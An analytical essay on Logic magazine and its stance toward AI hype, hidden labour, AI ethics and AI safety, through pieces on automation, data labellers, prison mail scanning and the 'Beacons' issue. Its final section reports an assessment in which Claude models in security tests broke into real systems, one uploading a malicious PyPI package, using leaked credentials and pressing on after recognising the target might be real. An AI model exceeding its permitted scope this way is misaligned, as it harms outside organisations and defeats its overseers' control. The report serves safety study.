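# Logic Magazine on AI Risk, Longtermism and Effective Altruism

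## The magazine, its editors and the terms of the dispute

Logic is a small left-wing American magazine about technology, first published in San Francisco in 2017. Since 2023 it has had new editors and a new name, Logic(s). It figures in the debate over the dangers of AI mainly because of two editorials, from December 2021 and May 2023, in which its editors at the time wrote about AI and catastrophe. Neither editorial mentions effective altruism or longtermism, the movement and the moral outlook that have done much to make human extinction a concern in AI research. Readers therefore have to infer what the editors would think of them, and can easily read too much into the editorials.

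### Founding and change of hands

Jim Fingal, Christa Hartsock, Ben Tarnoff, Xiaowei Wang and Moira Weigel settled on the idea for Logic in 2016 and published the first issue, "Intelligence", early in 2017, so accounts differ on the founding year. In *hello world*, a short editorial in the first issue, Fingal, Hartsock and colleagues explained that the mainstream conversation about technology had disappointed them. Then Donald Trump won the presidency, and for a while they wondered whether a technology magazine still had a point. They decided it did, partly because they thought technology had helped to produce Trump. They wrote that automation had upset the lives of many of his voters and social media had spread his rhetoric.

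Most of the founders had worked in technology. According to Harvard Magazine's *Logic Is a Little Magazine That Asks Big Questions*, a profile from March 2017, Tarnoff had moved to San Francisco for an engineering job, Fingal had joined a friend's music software company and Hartsock was a fellow at the nonprofit Code for America. Weigel was finishing a doctorate at Yale and had published a book on the invention of dating. They printed 500 copies of the first issue, and more than 60 percent of its cost went to the writers. In Leonard's *A New Tech Magazine For A New Movement*, Weigel later placed the magazine somewhere between TechCrunch, a news site for start-ups, and Jonathan Franzen, a novelist known for his complaints about the internet. The founders planned three issues a year, each on one theme, according to CLMP's *Logic Magazine*, an entry in a directory of small literary publishers.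 They wanted to examine the industry's "stories and myths" and to hear from the rank-and-file workers who build the technology.

Abdurahman and Wang (2022) announced in *Logic(s)* that they would take over the magazine's leadership in January 2023. J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who became editor in chief, directed the project We Be Imagining, and Wang was one of the magazine's five founders. They wrote that the core team was mostly unpaid, burnout was a constant worry, and subscriptions were the only income. They also thought the founders had largely done what they set out to do. In their view, technology journalism still resembled the product reviews it had grown out of when Logic started, and discussion of technology had since deepened.

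The new leaders wanted "the first queer Black and Asian tech magazine", with more coverage of Asia, Africa and software in public agencies. Their examples include the systems that decide who gets Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, and the biometric registration of refugees. They kept what they called the founders' commitment to "an anti-capitalist framework". They also had doubts about the term "artificial intelligence". Like the law centre at Georgetown University from which they took this view, they thought the term obscures which technology a writer is discussing.

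Logic(s) looks dormant, though its next issue may only be late. At the relaunch, Logic(s)'s *Pitch Us* promised three issues a year. Incite, the Columbia University institute that supported the magazine, lists two issues for 2023 and two for 2024 on its page *Logic(s) Magazine*. Only one followed in 2025, issue 23, "Land", whose contents, including Garcia's short story *Lincoln and the Harvester C-100* (2025), are dated 1 November. Incite now marks the magazine as a completed project, 2023–2025. In the blurb for Logic(s)'s *Issue 23*, the editors wrote that they had left the institute "by the skin of our teeth" and asked readers to donate, subscribe or become members. In mid-2026 Logic(s) was still selling back issues and describing itself as a twice-yearly magazine, but "Land" was the latest issue in its shop. There is no sign of a closing announcement.

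### The 2017 manifesto

Logic's first issue also carried a manifesto, *Disruption*, signed "The Editors", which criticizes how journalists cover tech. *Disruption* argues that communications teams give reporters an appealing anecdote about a company's founder (in the editors' parody, a man named Chad has his idea over a ham sandwich), and that the reporters use it because they are underpaid and have to file by the end of the day. News editors want stories that people will share, and caricatures are shared widely. As the manifesto puts it, "Tech is either brilliant or banal, heroic or heinous." In such coverage, the best minds of a generation are either curing cancer or building a slightly quicker way for people to buy weed, and the "robots will either free us from drudgery or destroy civilization."

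In that last sentence, the editors put the hopeful prediction and the fearful one side by side and objected to both as stories. They complained that such stories always concern the same handful of people, the boy genius or the billionaire or the men racing each other to Mars, when everyone uses technology and has it used on them. The sentence does not show that they dismissed AI risk early on. They gave no argument that either prediction was false, and a caricature can exaggerate something real. They also did not think the times were safe, and a few paragraphs later wrote of "great peril and possibility".

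So they proposed asking instead how the tools work, who finances and builds them, whom they "enrich" and whom they "impoverish," and which futures they make feasible or rule out.

Someone who asks how likely an AI catastrophe is wants a different sort of answer, the probability of a defined event by a defined date. Multiplying that probability by the size of the loss gives an expected loss, which can be compared with other dangers when deciding where to spend money. Suppose two companies each run a 1 percent risk of an accident that would kill a million people, so the expected toll is 10,000 deaths in both cases. The first company's owners keep all the profit and live far away, while the second company belongs to the town next to the plant. The manifesto's questions would have very different answers in the two cases, but the expected toll doesn't reflect that difference.

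Conversely, you can know exactly who paid for a system and who profits from it without knowing whether the chance of disaster is 1 percent or 20 percent. Ownership may well affect that chance, because a firm in a hurry skips tests, but somebody still has to estimate by how much, and the manifesto's questions don't cover this.

Its last question, about foreclosed futures, comes closest to a worry about extinction, which would foreclose all of them, but the editors did not take it in that direction. Fingal and colleagues described the danger they saw in 2017 as an administration that would "hunt undesirables with databases and drones". In that description, a government targets particular people using machines that work as ordered.

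### Safety, ethics and the far future

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. *AI safety* is the field that works to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over very capable ones. *Alignment* is the problem, within that field, of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. *AI ethics* is the field that studies harms such as discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour and concentrated power, mostly in systems already in use.

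*Effective altruism* is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to find where money and effort do the most good. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. If far more people could live in the future than are alive now, extinction is much worse than a disaster that leaves enough survivors to rebuild, because it also prevents all the later lives. An effective altruist who accepts this has a reason to spend on preventing extinction even if it looks unlikely.

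However, a person can hold one of these positions without the others. Many effective altruists donate to fight malaria. An engineer may work on alignment because she expects trouble within her lifetime, and have no opinion about the distant future. An objection to longtermism therefore doesn't refute her reasons, and criticism of AI safety doesn't apply to charity.

People in AI ethics and people in AI safety have quarrelled for years over which harms should come first. Ethics critics point to people who have already lost a benefit or been wrongly flagged to the police because of software, and object that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from them. Safety researchers reply that a catastrophe that killed everyone would be worse than any current injustice, and that people would have to prevent it because nobody would be left to put it right afterwards.

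They also disagree about who is to blame. People in AI ethics usually blame a company or public agency that chose to build or buy a system and stood to gain from it. In *Medicine and the Body*, an issue description for Logic(s), Abdurahman, Jones and Falco (2024) took this side without reservation. They called "AI" a commercial marketing term and traced the technologies sold under that name to "human intention and political insistence". Safety researchers worry about systems doing what nobody intended, which this description leaves out. If that can happen, even a well-meaning or publicly owned laboratory could cause a disaster.

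A program that strikes sick people off a benefit roll because the agency ordered it to meets the definition of alignment, but for a researcher in AI ethics its obedience is exactly what is wrong. Putting better people in charge of the agency does not by itself guarantee that the next, more capable program will do as they ask. The two camps therefore contradict each other on blame less than they seem to, because they are mostly describing different failures. Their real conflict is over priority, because a grant or a parliamentary hearing that goes to one set of harms does not go to the other.

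### How far a magazine can have a view

Logic's founders were wary of the idea that the magazine took sides. Weigel told Leonard that it was not "an activist publication with a line we're pushing" and that editors and contributors shared a set of questions. *Be shameless* (2021), The Stanford Daily's report on a talk by four of the founders, gave the same impression. These accounts somewhat understate the magazine's politics. Fingal had told Harvard Magazine in 2017 that politics was very much at the core of the enterprise, and Abdurahman and Wang wrote of a shared anti-capitalist framework. Readers can infer from that framework whom the editors are likely to suspect, but not what probability they would put on human extinction, or whether they would put one on it at all.

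The best evidence of what the editors thought is what they signed as editors. The contents page of Logic's fifth issue, *Failure*, lists a piece by "The Editors" under its own heading, apart from the features by named writers, and the 2017 manifesto has the same collective signature. But the editors changed over time. Abdurahman (2021) wrote the December editorial, *A Body of Work That Cannot Be Ignored*, with contributions from Tarnoff and Alex Blasdel, a year before taking charge of the magazine. Of the five people who signed the first issue's opening editorial, only Wang was among the leaders named for 2023, so what the editors wrote in 2017 is weak evidence about Logic(s) in 2023.

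Opinions an editor expresses in a book or a newspaper are the editor's own. The views of other left-wing critics of effective altruism are not evidence of Logic's views, even if they sound similar.

Essays and interviews fall in between. The editors chose them and often sought them out. The Stanford Daily reported that Weigel once sat in on a Harvard law professor's seminar and asked him for an article in front of the class. The editors also worked on the texts, and when Logic(s) advertised for contributing editors, the duties included changes to a first draft up to "a wholesale rewrite". An essay in the magazine therefore reflects its editors' influence more than a letter to a newspaper would. Still, Logic(s)'s *Pitch Guidelines* ask would-be contributors for specific detail, a reason why the piece matters and what puts them in a position to write it, but not for agreement with the editors.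 The relaunch also widened the magazine's range. Issues grew from about eleven articles to an average of twenty-five pieces, including poetry and fashion, according to Logic(s) (2024).

Garcia's story in the "Land" issue shows how badly wrong it can go to infer the editors' views from what they publish. Most of the story is narrated by Lincoln, a cheerful farm robot and the world's first self-aware artificial intelligence, who saves an old woman's garden from a demolition machine that will not depart from its instructions. The editors distrust the words "artificial intelligence", and publishing the story suggests that they liked it, not that they expect self-aware machines or have taken up the alignment problem. Their choice of an argumentative essay tells us more, since people seldom commission and rewrite an argument that they think worthless, but editors can think an argument worth printing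 without agreeing with it.

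## AI hype, hidden labour and technical fixes: four pieces from the magazine

Logic and Logic(s) printed several pieces about exaggerated claims of what machines can do or fix. In an early interview, a data scientist made fun of people who expect robots to kill us. Astra Taylor, Julian Posada and Phillip Vance Smith II later wrote about the people who do the hidden work behind such machines, or who pay for them. AI has since become far more capable than the data scientist expected, so it matters which of these arguments depended on AI staying weak.

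### The robots that fall over

Logic's editors interviewed an anonymous data scientist in November 2016 and had so much material that they ran the interview in four parts. In their introduction to *The Smart, the Stupid, and the Catastrophically Scary*, they asked whether data science and AI were likely to have anything like the impact that the media hype suggested. The data scientist doubted that they would.

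The main targets were start-ups that promise "strong AI", a machine with human-level intelligence. In The Next Web's *Why most data scientists are frauds, according to a data scientist* (2017), an excerpt from the interview, the data scientist describes their founders as people with good credentials in a neighbouring field, such as physics or electrical engineering. The data scientist says people with doctorates in AI don't start such companies because, after years of building bad models and watching robots fall over, they know the field's limits too well to claim they have the secret of human-level AI.

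The data scientist also admitted to benefiting from hype. Explaining a complicated series of mathematical operations to a customer is hard, but a customer who has heard of "big data machine learning" already wants it. The data scientist claimed to sell honest services under this label, and if that is true, a product can work even when the talk around it is inflated. The term "artificial intelligence" had a worse reputation after a long history of overpromising, and it was increasingly used by "yahoos and Elon Musk types who think robots are going to kill us".

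The claim about doctorates was wrong even in 2016. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. The inference was also weak, because someone who has spent years watching robots fall over knows how bad robots are now, and perhaps how hard each improvement was, but can't tell from that how good robots will be in ten years.

Robots turned out to be much better. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. This was a proof of concept, but a robot with that success rate does not mostly fall over. If the figure holds for each part, a robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift still leaves 40 for somebody else to sort out.

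The change is greater in mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described OpenAI's newly released AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the great open problems in the theory of computation. The result implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast algorithm can do it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

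The forecast about capability failed. The joke about yahoos rested on the same belief, that AI was nowhere near what films depict, so anyone who still dismisses AI catastrophe on that ground needs a new reason. But the failed forecast doesn't show that the fear is correct. A system that can prove a hard theorem may have no tendency to harm anyone or escape control, and anyone who thinks otherwise has to argue for that separately.

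In another excerpt, The Next Web's *The future of FinTech is racist, according to this anonymous data scientist* (2017), the data scientist was much more worried about lenders that use machine learning to score loan applicants. One such company had planned to use people's social media profiles but dropped the idea. According to the data scientist, a profile reveals a person's name and friends, from which a model can tell whether the person is Black.

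Forbidding the lender to use race doesn't solve this. Suppose a lender has 100 other facts about each applicant. Those facts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and with enough data a model can find the combinations that predict who will default. Some of those combinations also track race. The data scientist was disturbed to see a credit model give more weight to the share of Black residents in a zip code than to the borrower's debts relative to income. If you delete the zip code data, the model finds something that correlates with it, and a regulator has to decide how many steps removed from race a variable must be before a lender may use it.

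The data scientist did not blame the machines, arguing that they optimize what people tell them to and that the results reflect the society that produced the data. That is close to the usual view in AI ethics, but it also resembles the alignment problem. The lender asked only for fewer defaults but got discrimination as well, and a rule against the obvious route led the model to a less obvious one. The data scientist laughed at killer robots, but the credit model is a small, everyday case of what alignment researchers fear from stronger systems. The main difference is that a regulator can inspect a credit model and a lender can switch it off.

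### Taylor's kiosk

*The Automation Charade* (2018), by the writer and documentary film-maker Astra Taylor, is about work. It begins with the American fast-food workers who went on strike in 2013 for a wage of $15 an hour. The Employment Policies Institute, a conservative think tank, responded with a full-page newspaper advertisement claiming that the strikers were really fighting technology and that a higher wage would bring more machines, even in the kitchen. Ed Rensi, a former chief executive of McDonald's, made the same prediction and later announced in Forbes that it had come true, because McDonald's was installing touchscreen kiosks across the country.

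Taylor watched McDonald's video of its kiosks and was struck by how little automation it showed. Before, a paid employee entered each customer's order. Now customers enter their own orders, unpaid, while employees stand nearby and bring the food to the tables. Taylor calls this *fauxtomation*, meaning apparent automation that depends on hidden or unpaid human work.

The example is slightly less clear-cut than she makes it. Suppose that ordering used to take a minute of the customer's time and a minute of the cashier's, and that the kiosk takes 90 seconds of the customer's. The machine has saved some labour, because total work has fallen from 120 seconds to 90. But the customer now does more than before, and the paid work, which is what interests the company, has dropped from 60 seconds to zero. Taylor's point still holds, because she wrote that employers may cut jobs and wages while people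 go on working alongside or behind the machines.

Taylor also gives an older example. *More Work for Mother*, by the historian Ruth Cowan, showed that electric irons and vacuum cleaners added to housewives' chores, partly because standards of cleanliness rose. Taylor takes from socialist feminism the idea that capitalism grows by hiding certain kinds of work and refusing to pay for them. She later discusses content moderators, who look at beheadings and animal torture all day so that social media users don't have to. Users tend to credit an algorithm for the moderators' work. Adrian Chen, who co-directed a documentary about moderators, said that more people do this work than Facebook or Google officially employ.

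Taylor says that employers benefit. A worker who believes a machine is about to replace her is less likely to ask for a raise, and an employer who blames technology doesn't have to defend his own decision to pay little. This answers the question about winners and losers that the editors asked in their 2017 manifesto, and it holds whether or not the machine works. If the kiosk had abolished the cashier's job, the threat would have been just as useful to Rensi and harder for the strikers to counter.

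She saw little evidence that robots would take most jobs in the near future, according to the summary in e-flux's *The Rise of the Robots Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. Eight years later, this forecast looks right. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech. It also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend.

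The layoff count is imprecise. If managers like to blame technology for their own decisions, as Taylor's essay suggests, some of the 208,000 people lost their jobs for other reasons. But the count also leaves out companies that stop hiring junior designers because of AI without laying anyone off. *The Future Is Rosie?* (Riek and Irani, 2025) cites scholars who think that industry has adopted automation much faster since the start of the pandemic. Even so, the true number would have to be many times higher to show that robots are taking most jobs.

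Oddly, her forecast held while the data scientist's failed, though both assumed that people oversell machines. One explanation is that firms are slow to reorganize around a new tool, in which case the layoffs may come later. Taylor also wrote of a "myth of human obsolescence", and this part of her case does depend on what machines can do. If they come to do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, obsolescence will no longer be a myth, and it will matter even more who owns the machines.

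Fauxtomation has also become harder to diagnose. *AI's AURA* (Vora and Atanasoski, 2026) describes a Tesla event in October 2024 where humanoid robots served cocktails and mingled with the guests. People were helping to operate the robots remotely. Pendergrast's *Performing Automation* mentions the remote human assistants behind "self-driving" cars. Anyone who had learned from such cases to look for a hidden operator would have been right about Tesla's robots but wrong about the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, because no human had a proof to supply.

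### Labellers in Venezuela

Posada's essay "Family Units", in issue 15, is about workers who prepare the data used to train AI systems. A worker might draw a box around every pedestrian in a street photograph, so that a program for driverless cars can learn from thousands of such boxes. AI companies and research institutions hire people for these tasks through online platforms, often in countries where incomes are low. In *Family Units*, jboy quotes Posada as writing that Venezuela's political and economic crisis, the pandemic and remote schooling had "turned out to be productive" for the platforms, their clients and their investors.

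Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024) cites an MIT Technology Review investigation, which estimated that 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with platforms such as Spare5 and Hive Micro by mid-2018 and made up three quarters of their workforces. Developers often hire a contractor that subcontracts the work to another, which makes it hard for workers to unionise or even know whom to bargain with.

Some workers were glad to have the work. AI Now Institute's *Why AI Needs Ethics from Below* describes Juan, a Venezuelan who joined on a close relative's recommendation and liked working at home, at his own pace and near his family. This doesn't contradict Posada. A job can be the best one available to Juan and still be cheap for the buyer because his other options are so bad. Terms also varied. *How do platforms pay data workers?*, by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, examines a scheme that Remotasks,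 a subsidiary of the AI data company Scale AI, ran in Venezuela in 2020 and 2021. To attract workers, it offered better access to training and a minimum hourly wage.

The essay's title fits what Posada found elsewhere. In *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work* (Posada, 2022), 38 Latin American platform workers described a market with very little regulation. They relied on their families and neighbours for support, so their badly paid work depended on other work that nobody paid for, much as in Taylor's account of the household.

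Taylor's moderators do a job that users believe a machine is doing, whereas the labellers help to build a machine that may later do the job by itself. This difference matters for the argument about hype, because a machine can depend on hidden labour and still be real. However capable the machine becomes, the people who labelled its data may not have been paid fairly. Posada still holds to the argument now that AI is far stronger. In *Platform Extractivism*, a book that the University of California Press scheduled for October 2026, Posada argues that making AI datasets exploits economic instability.

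### A scanner for prison mail

Phillip Vance Smith II wrote for issue 19 from a prison in North Carolina, where he is serving a life sentence for murder. He also edits a prison newspaper, as he notes in *Streaming Behind Bars*. His report for Logic, *Lost in Transit Digitization*, describes the use of a scanner to address drugs in prison. This is the magazine's clearest case of *techno-solutionism*, which means treating a social or political problem as one that a technical product can fix.

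Prison officials in North Carolina said smugglers were soaking letters in drugs such as fentanyl and K2, a synthetic cannabinoid, so the state hired a company called TextBehind. Families now send their letters to a post office box in Maryland, where TextBehind scans them and destroys the originals. Prisoners in such systems get a printout or read the letter on a screen, between two days and three weeks later than before. Some letters arrive with pages missing, and others never arrive.

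Families can avoid the delay by writing through TextBehind's app. Each message costs $1.29, more than twice the price of a stamp, so a family that writes twice a week would spend about $134 a year. Anyone who can pay $24.95 in advance gets 35 credits, at about 71 cents each, but Smith points out that prisoners' families are mostly poor and will often pay the full price. The state paid nothing, because the company earns its money from these fees. Under the terms TextBehind offered one county jail, the jail would owe $1.59 for every item of mail if it brought in a competitor.

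Whether the scanners work is disputed. Officials pointed to a fall in disciplinary cases for drug use in two successive years and said that drugs in ordinary mail had been "all but eliminated". The Prison Policy Initiative, a research and advocacy group, reported in 2022 that mail scanning had no measurable effect on whether drugs got in. Both may be right, because staff can also bring drugs in. In 2021, prosecutors charged a North Carolina prison sergeant with smuggling. Wesley McMillan, a prisoner whom Smith interviewed, said that fewer positive tests might just reflect fewer tests. The pandemic also began during those two years and changed so much in prisons that a simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence. Comparing prisons that began scanning at different times, with a record of how many tests each one ran, would provide much better evidence than either side has.

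Smith thinks the real product is surveillance. TextBehind lets investigators search mail going back at least seven years, including the letters of people who have since left prison. Smart Communications, another scanning company, offered investigators the sender's internet address and location. Stephanie Krent, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, told Smith she couldn't see how storing mail for seven years helps keep contraband out. This seems to me the strongest point in the report, because a system that deleted each scan after delivery would stop just as many drugs. The federal prison system also tried scanning, and the Knight Institute sued in August 2021 for records of that pilot.

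Smith argues that the mail scanner blocks one route for drugs while they come in through another, and that the people who chose it don't bear the burden. A technical fix need not have either fault. Alignment research tries to remove a flaw in the AI system itself, so it could succeed where a mail scanner fails, although Smith's questions about who bears the burden and who gets the data would still need answers.

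McMillan did not expect North Carolina to give up TextBehind, and other places have made the same choice. Scalawag's *Abandon All Connection, Ye Who Enter Here* (2026) traces the practice from jails in San Mateo County, California, which stopped accepting paper mail in 2021, to Texas's much larger prison system.

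## The 2021 "Beacons" issue: AI ethics and the atomic scientists

Logic published its fifteenth issue, "Beacons", in December 2021. In the editorial, Abdurahman compared AI with the atomic bomb and wrote that it presents "major stakes for all of humanity". People who fear human extinction from AI use similar language, but Abdurahman had a different danger and remedy in mind.

Abdurahman posted the essay "On the Moral Collapse of AI Ethics" on 8 December 2020. Tarnoff read it that month and sent a private message asking Abdurahman to write for Logic. Abdurahman asked to edit a whole issue instead. In its shop, Logic describes the result as a "vision for abolitionist technologies", where "abolitionist" refers to the movement to abolish prisons and police. Abdurahman was only a guest editor then, and later said in Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues' *Economies of Virtue* (2022), a collection of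 essays and interviews on AI ethics, that Tarnoff and Weigel "really didn't interfere". The editorial is therefore better evidence of Abdurahman's views than of the founders'. Tarnoff added a postscript but wrote that he didn't presume to speak for the magazine as a whole.

### What the atomic scientists did

The editorial opens in June 1945, when seven scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, advised against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations on "the desert or a barren island". The scientists advised against even a demonstration if the government thought an international agreement on nuclear weapons was unlikely, because a demonstration would lead other countries to start building their own bombs sooner.

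Abdurahman thinks the scientists should have taken their knowledge out of the laboratory and built a mass movement. Instead they waited until the last moment, two months before the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and made "a moral appeal to the American empire", which would never listen.

The government didn't listen. The scientists wrote their report for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, although Abdurahman says they appealed to President Truman. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), one of Stimson's aides falsely told Franck that the secretary was out of town, and Stimson may never have seen the report. On 1 June, a government committee had already recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. A later petition received 136 signatures at two Manhattan Project sites, but neither Truman nor Stimson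 saw it before Hiroshima.

The mass movement is harder to imagine, because a scientist who took the matter to the public in June 1945 risked prison. A notice on the report's first page warned that the Espionage Act prohibited revealing its contents to any unauthorized person.

"Moral appeal" is also a poor description of what Franck and colleagues wrote. They worried about the indiscriminate killing of civilians, but most of their case concerned American interests. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead (the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949) and thought America's crowded cities would make it an easy target. They said one argument for delay held "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". So an appeal to the government's self-interest failed too. This supports Abdurahman's pessimism about letters but suggests the scientists'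 mistake, if they made one, was less naive than the editorial implies.

After the war, some of the scientists took their case to the public. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the committee behind the report became the basis of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the report, co-wrote an article for *Life* magazine that October. Their campaign did not stop the arms race. Protest achieved more later, when public alarm about fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The scientists had only had about eight weeks, and a movement needs years, though it can evidently win things that a letter can't.

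### Google and Timnit Gebru

Abdurahman thought of these physicists in December 2020, when Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its ethical AI team. The dispute was over a paper on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and now run chatbots. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) recommended weighing the environmental and financial costs before building such models. It also called on developers to choose and document their training data carefully, and on researchers to look for alternatives to ever larger models. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. That is a poor description of a system that proves open conjectures, but the paper's advice about costs and data doesn't depend on it.

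Gebru gave her side in an interview with MIT Technology Review that month. A vice-president had told her team in November to retract the paper. She spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply and asked for a conversation, but was only asked to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or taken the authors' names off it. Google said the paper had gaps and overlooked relevant research. Gebru pointed out that it had 128 citations and that she had sent it to many of the people it cited, including some likely to disagree.

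She lost her job on 2 December. Phan and colleagues record that Google said she had resigned, which she denies. Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* reports that the conference accepted the paper she and her co-authors had submitted nine days after she lost her job. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition in protest.

Abdurahman was on Gebru's side but thought the protesters had repeated Franck's mistake by asking Google's executives to apologise and reinstate her, a demand "in no way commensurate with the threat we face". In the editorial, the threat is that AI concentrates power, deepens existing hierarchies and speeds up the ecological crisis. Abdurahman explains this through *racial capitalism*, the thesis that capitalism developed through racial hierarchy and still depends on it. On this view, Google used Gebru's ideas and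 reputation and then disposed of her, much as Amazon treated the warehouse workers trying to organise in Bessemer, Alabama.

The argument is that AI affects everyone, but companies and states develop it to increase their own profit and power. They will refuse appeals to their conscience, because agreeing would mean giving up the profit and power they are building AI to gain. On this view, only people with power of their own can make them stop, so workers, tenants and technologists have to organise together and share what they know about refusing these systems or limiting the harm.

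The middle step is too strong as a general rule. In *Economies of Virtue*, Jake Goldenfein recalls that a conference of privacy scholars dropped the data company Palantir as a sponsor after an open letter and pressure from academics, though a conference has much less to lose than Google. Abdurahman hadn't given up on letters either, and worked on one asking the organisers of FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing, whether they would support research for the police. The organisers declined to take a position. But Lilly Irani, who also worked on the letter, told Phan and colleagues that writing it had forced the signatories to clarify what they objected to. If that is right, a letter that fails to persuade anyone can still help to start a movement, and the almost 7,000 people who signed the Google petition were possible recruits.

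Gebru told MIT Technology Review that tech companies would not regulate themselves, and asked for more independent research, outside oversight, and legal protection for employees and whistleblowers. These demands depend on a government that can be pressured to act, perhaps by a movement, but they are much more specific than anything in the editorial.

### A catastrophe that has already begun

The Bulletin that grew out of Franck's committee is best known for its Doomsday Clock, on which midnight represents global catastrophe. The clock was at 100 seconds to midnight when Abdurahman wrote. In January 2026 the Bulletin moved it to 85 seconds, the closest it has ever been (University of Chicago, *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026*, 2026).

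Abdurahman objects to the idea that a catastrophe is a single event or an exception to normal life. The objection comes from what the scholar SA Smythe calls Black study, a commitment to Black life and freedom that need not take place in a university department. Smythe argues that we are still in 1492, in the sense that the catastrophe that began with European contact with the Americas has continued ever since in changing forms. Abdurahman also credits Bedour Alagraa's work on "the interminable catastrophe".

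The difference is clearest in 1991, when the Cold War was ending and the Bulletin set the clock at 17 minutes to midnight, the safest reading in its history. By Smythe's account, the catastrophe was going on even then. Abdurahman would not be content to return to the conditions of 1991, though someone who only wants to keep the clock away from midnight might be.

However, a continuing catastrophe doesn't make a sudden one any less likely. A nuclear war would also kill the people who have suffered most since 1492 and end their chance of anything better. The objection is a strong argument against treating the present as safe and against counting only the harms that would reach everybody at once.

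The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock, also treats AI as more than a future danger. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) warns of AI in nuclear command systems and in the design of new pathogens, but also of false information that is already spreading. The Bulletin writes of the threats it covers that "because humans created them, we can control them". Alignment researchers doubt that this follows for AI. Abdurahman would more likely object to the word "we", since most people have no say in what Google builds.

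### Tarnoff against the experts

Tarnoff took up that problem in his postscript to Abdurahman's editorial. The founders' manifesto had called most tech writing "shallow and pointless", a claim he thought had become harder to defend. Since about 2017, a backlash against the tech industry, the "techlash", had made criticism of the industry much better informed. But Tarnoff also called the techlash "a mass credentialing event for a new class of experts", and named AI ethics among the fields that had gained money and attention from it.

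Tarnoff remembers a conference at which a prominent policy specialist proposed putting the "smartest people" from industry, government and academia in one room to work out a solution. He regards this as *technocracy*, or rule by experts. He grants that many of the experts do interesting work but objects that the arrangement leaves out the people whose lives technology reorders.

His alternative is to see technology "from below". He takes the idea from the feminist philosopher Nancy Hartsock, who argued that only the dominated can fully understand a system of domination, as Marx had argued about workers and class. Tarnoff extends this to technology and draws the political conclusion that people who see it from below can acquire the knowledge to govern it, citing C. L. R. James's line that every cook can govern.

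Smith's later report on prison mail shows how Hartsock's idea can be useful. A prisoner knows that letters arrive late or with pages missing, which an official looking at disciplinary statistics may not. But the prisoner knows this from receiving the letters. Nobody can learn from below about a failure that nobody has yet experienced, so somebody has to look for it with technical tools. Cooks could still decide whether to build the system, but they would need to hear what the people using those tools had found.

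Phan and colleagues quote Tarnoff and go further, arguing that AI ethics depends financially on the organisations it is supposed to hold to account and trains technocrats who serve the companies' interests. They acknowledge that they themselves started with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars and found the subject "eminently fundable". In the same volume, Irani describes a study that, in her view, let a hiring-software company set the terms of its own fairness audit. The company then presented the study as an independent check, to reassure city councils and regulators.

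The magazine therefore doesn't fit neatly on the AI ethics side of the quarrel with AI safety. Abdurahman and Tarnoff share the ethics researchers' concerns but distrust much of the profession that has formed around those concerns. That distrust doesn't make them allies of AI safety. Tarnoff doesn't mention that field, but his complaint seems to apply to it too, because it consists largely of experts, many of whom work for the companies that build the most capable systems.

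### When a system does what its owner did not want

Abdurahman asks who owns and directs AI. Alignment research can't answer this question, because a perfectly obedient system could still serve only Google. Whether the question makes alignment research unnecessary depends on how much ownership explains AI systems' misbehavior.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Each time, the task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. The same outside partner built all the tests.

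In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Its written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the systems as real at only about 1 percent of its steps.

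Anthropic's researchers then reran the episode from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88 percent of the reruns, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent, about as often as before. In another version, the researchers inserted a statement that the host was on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 percent of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

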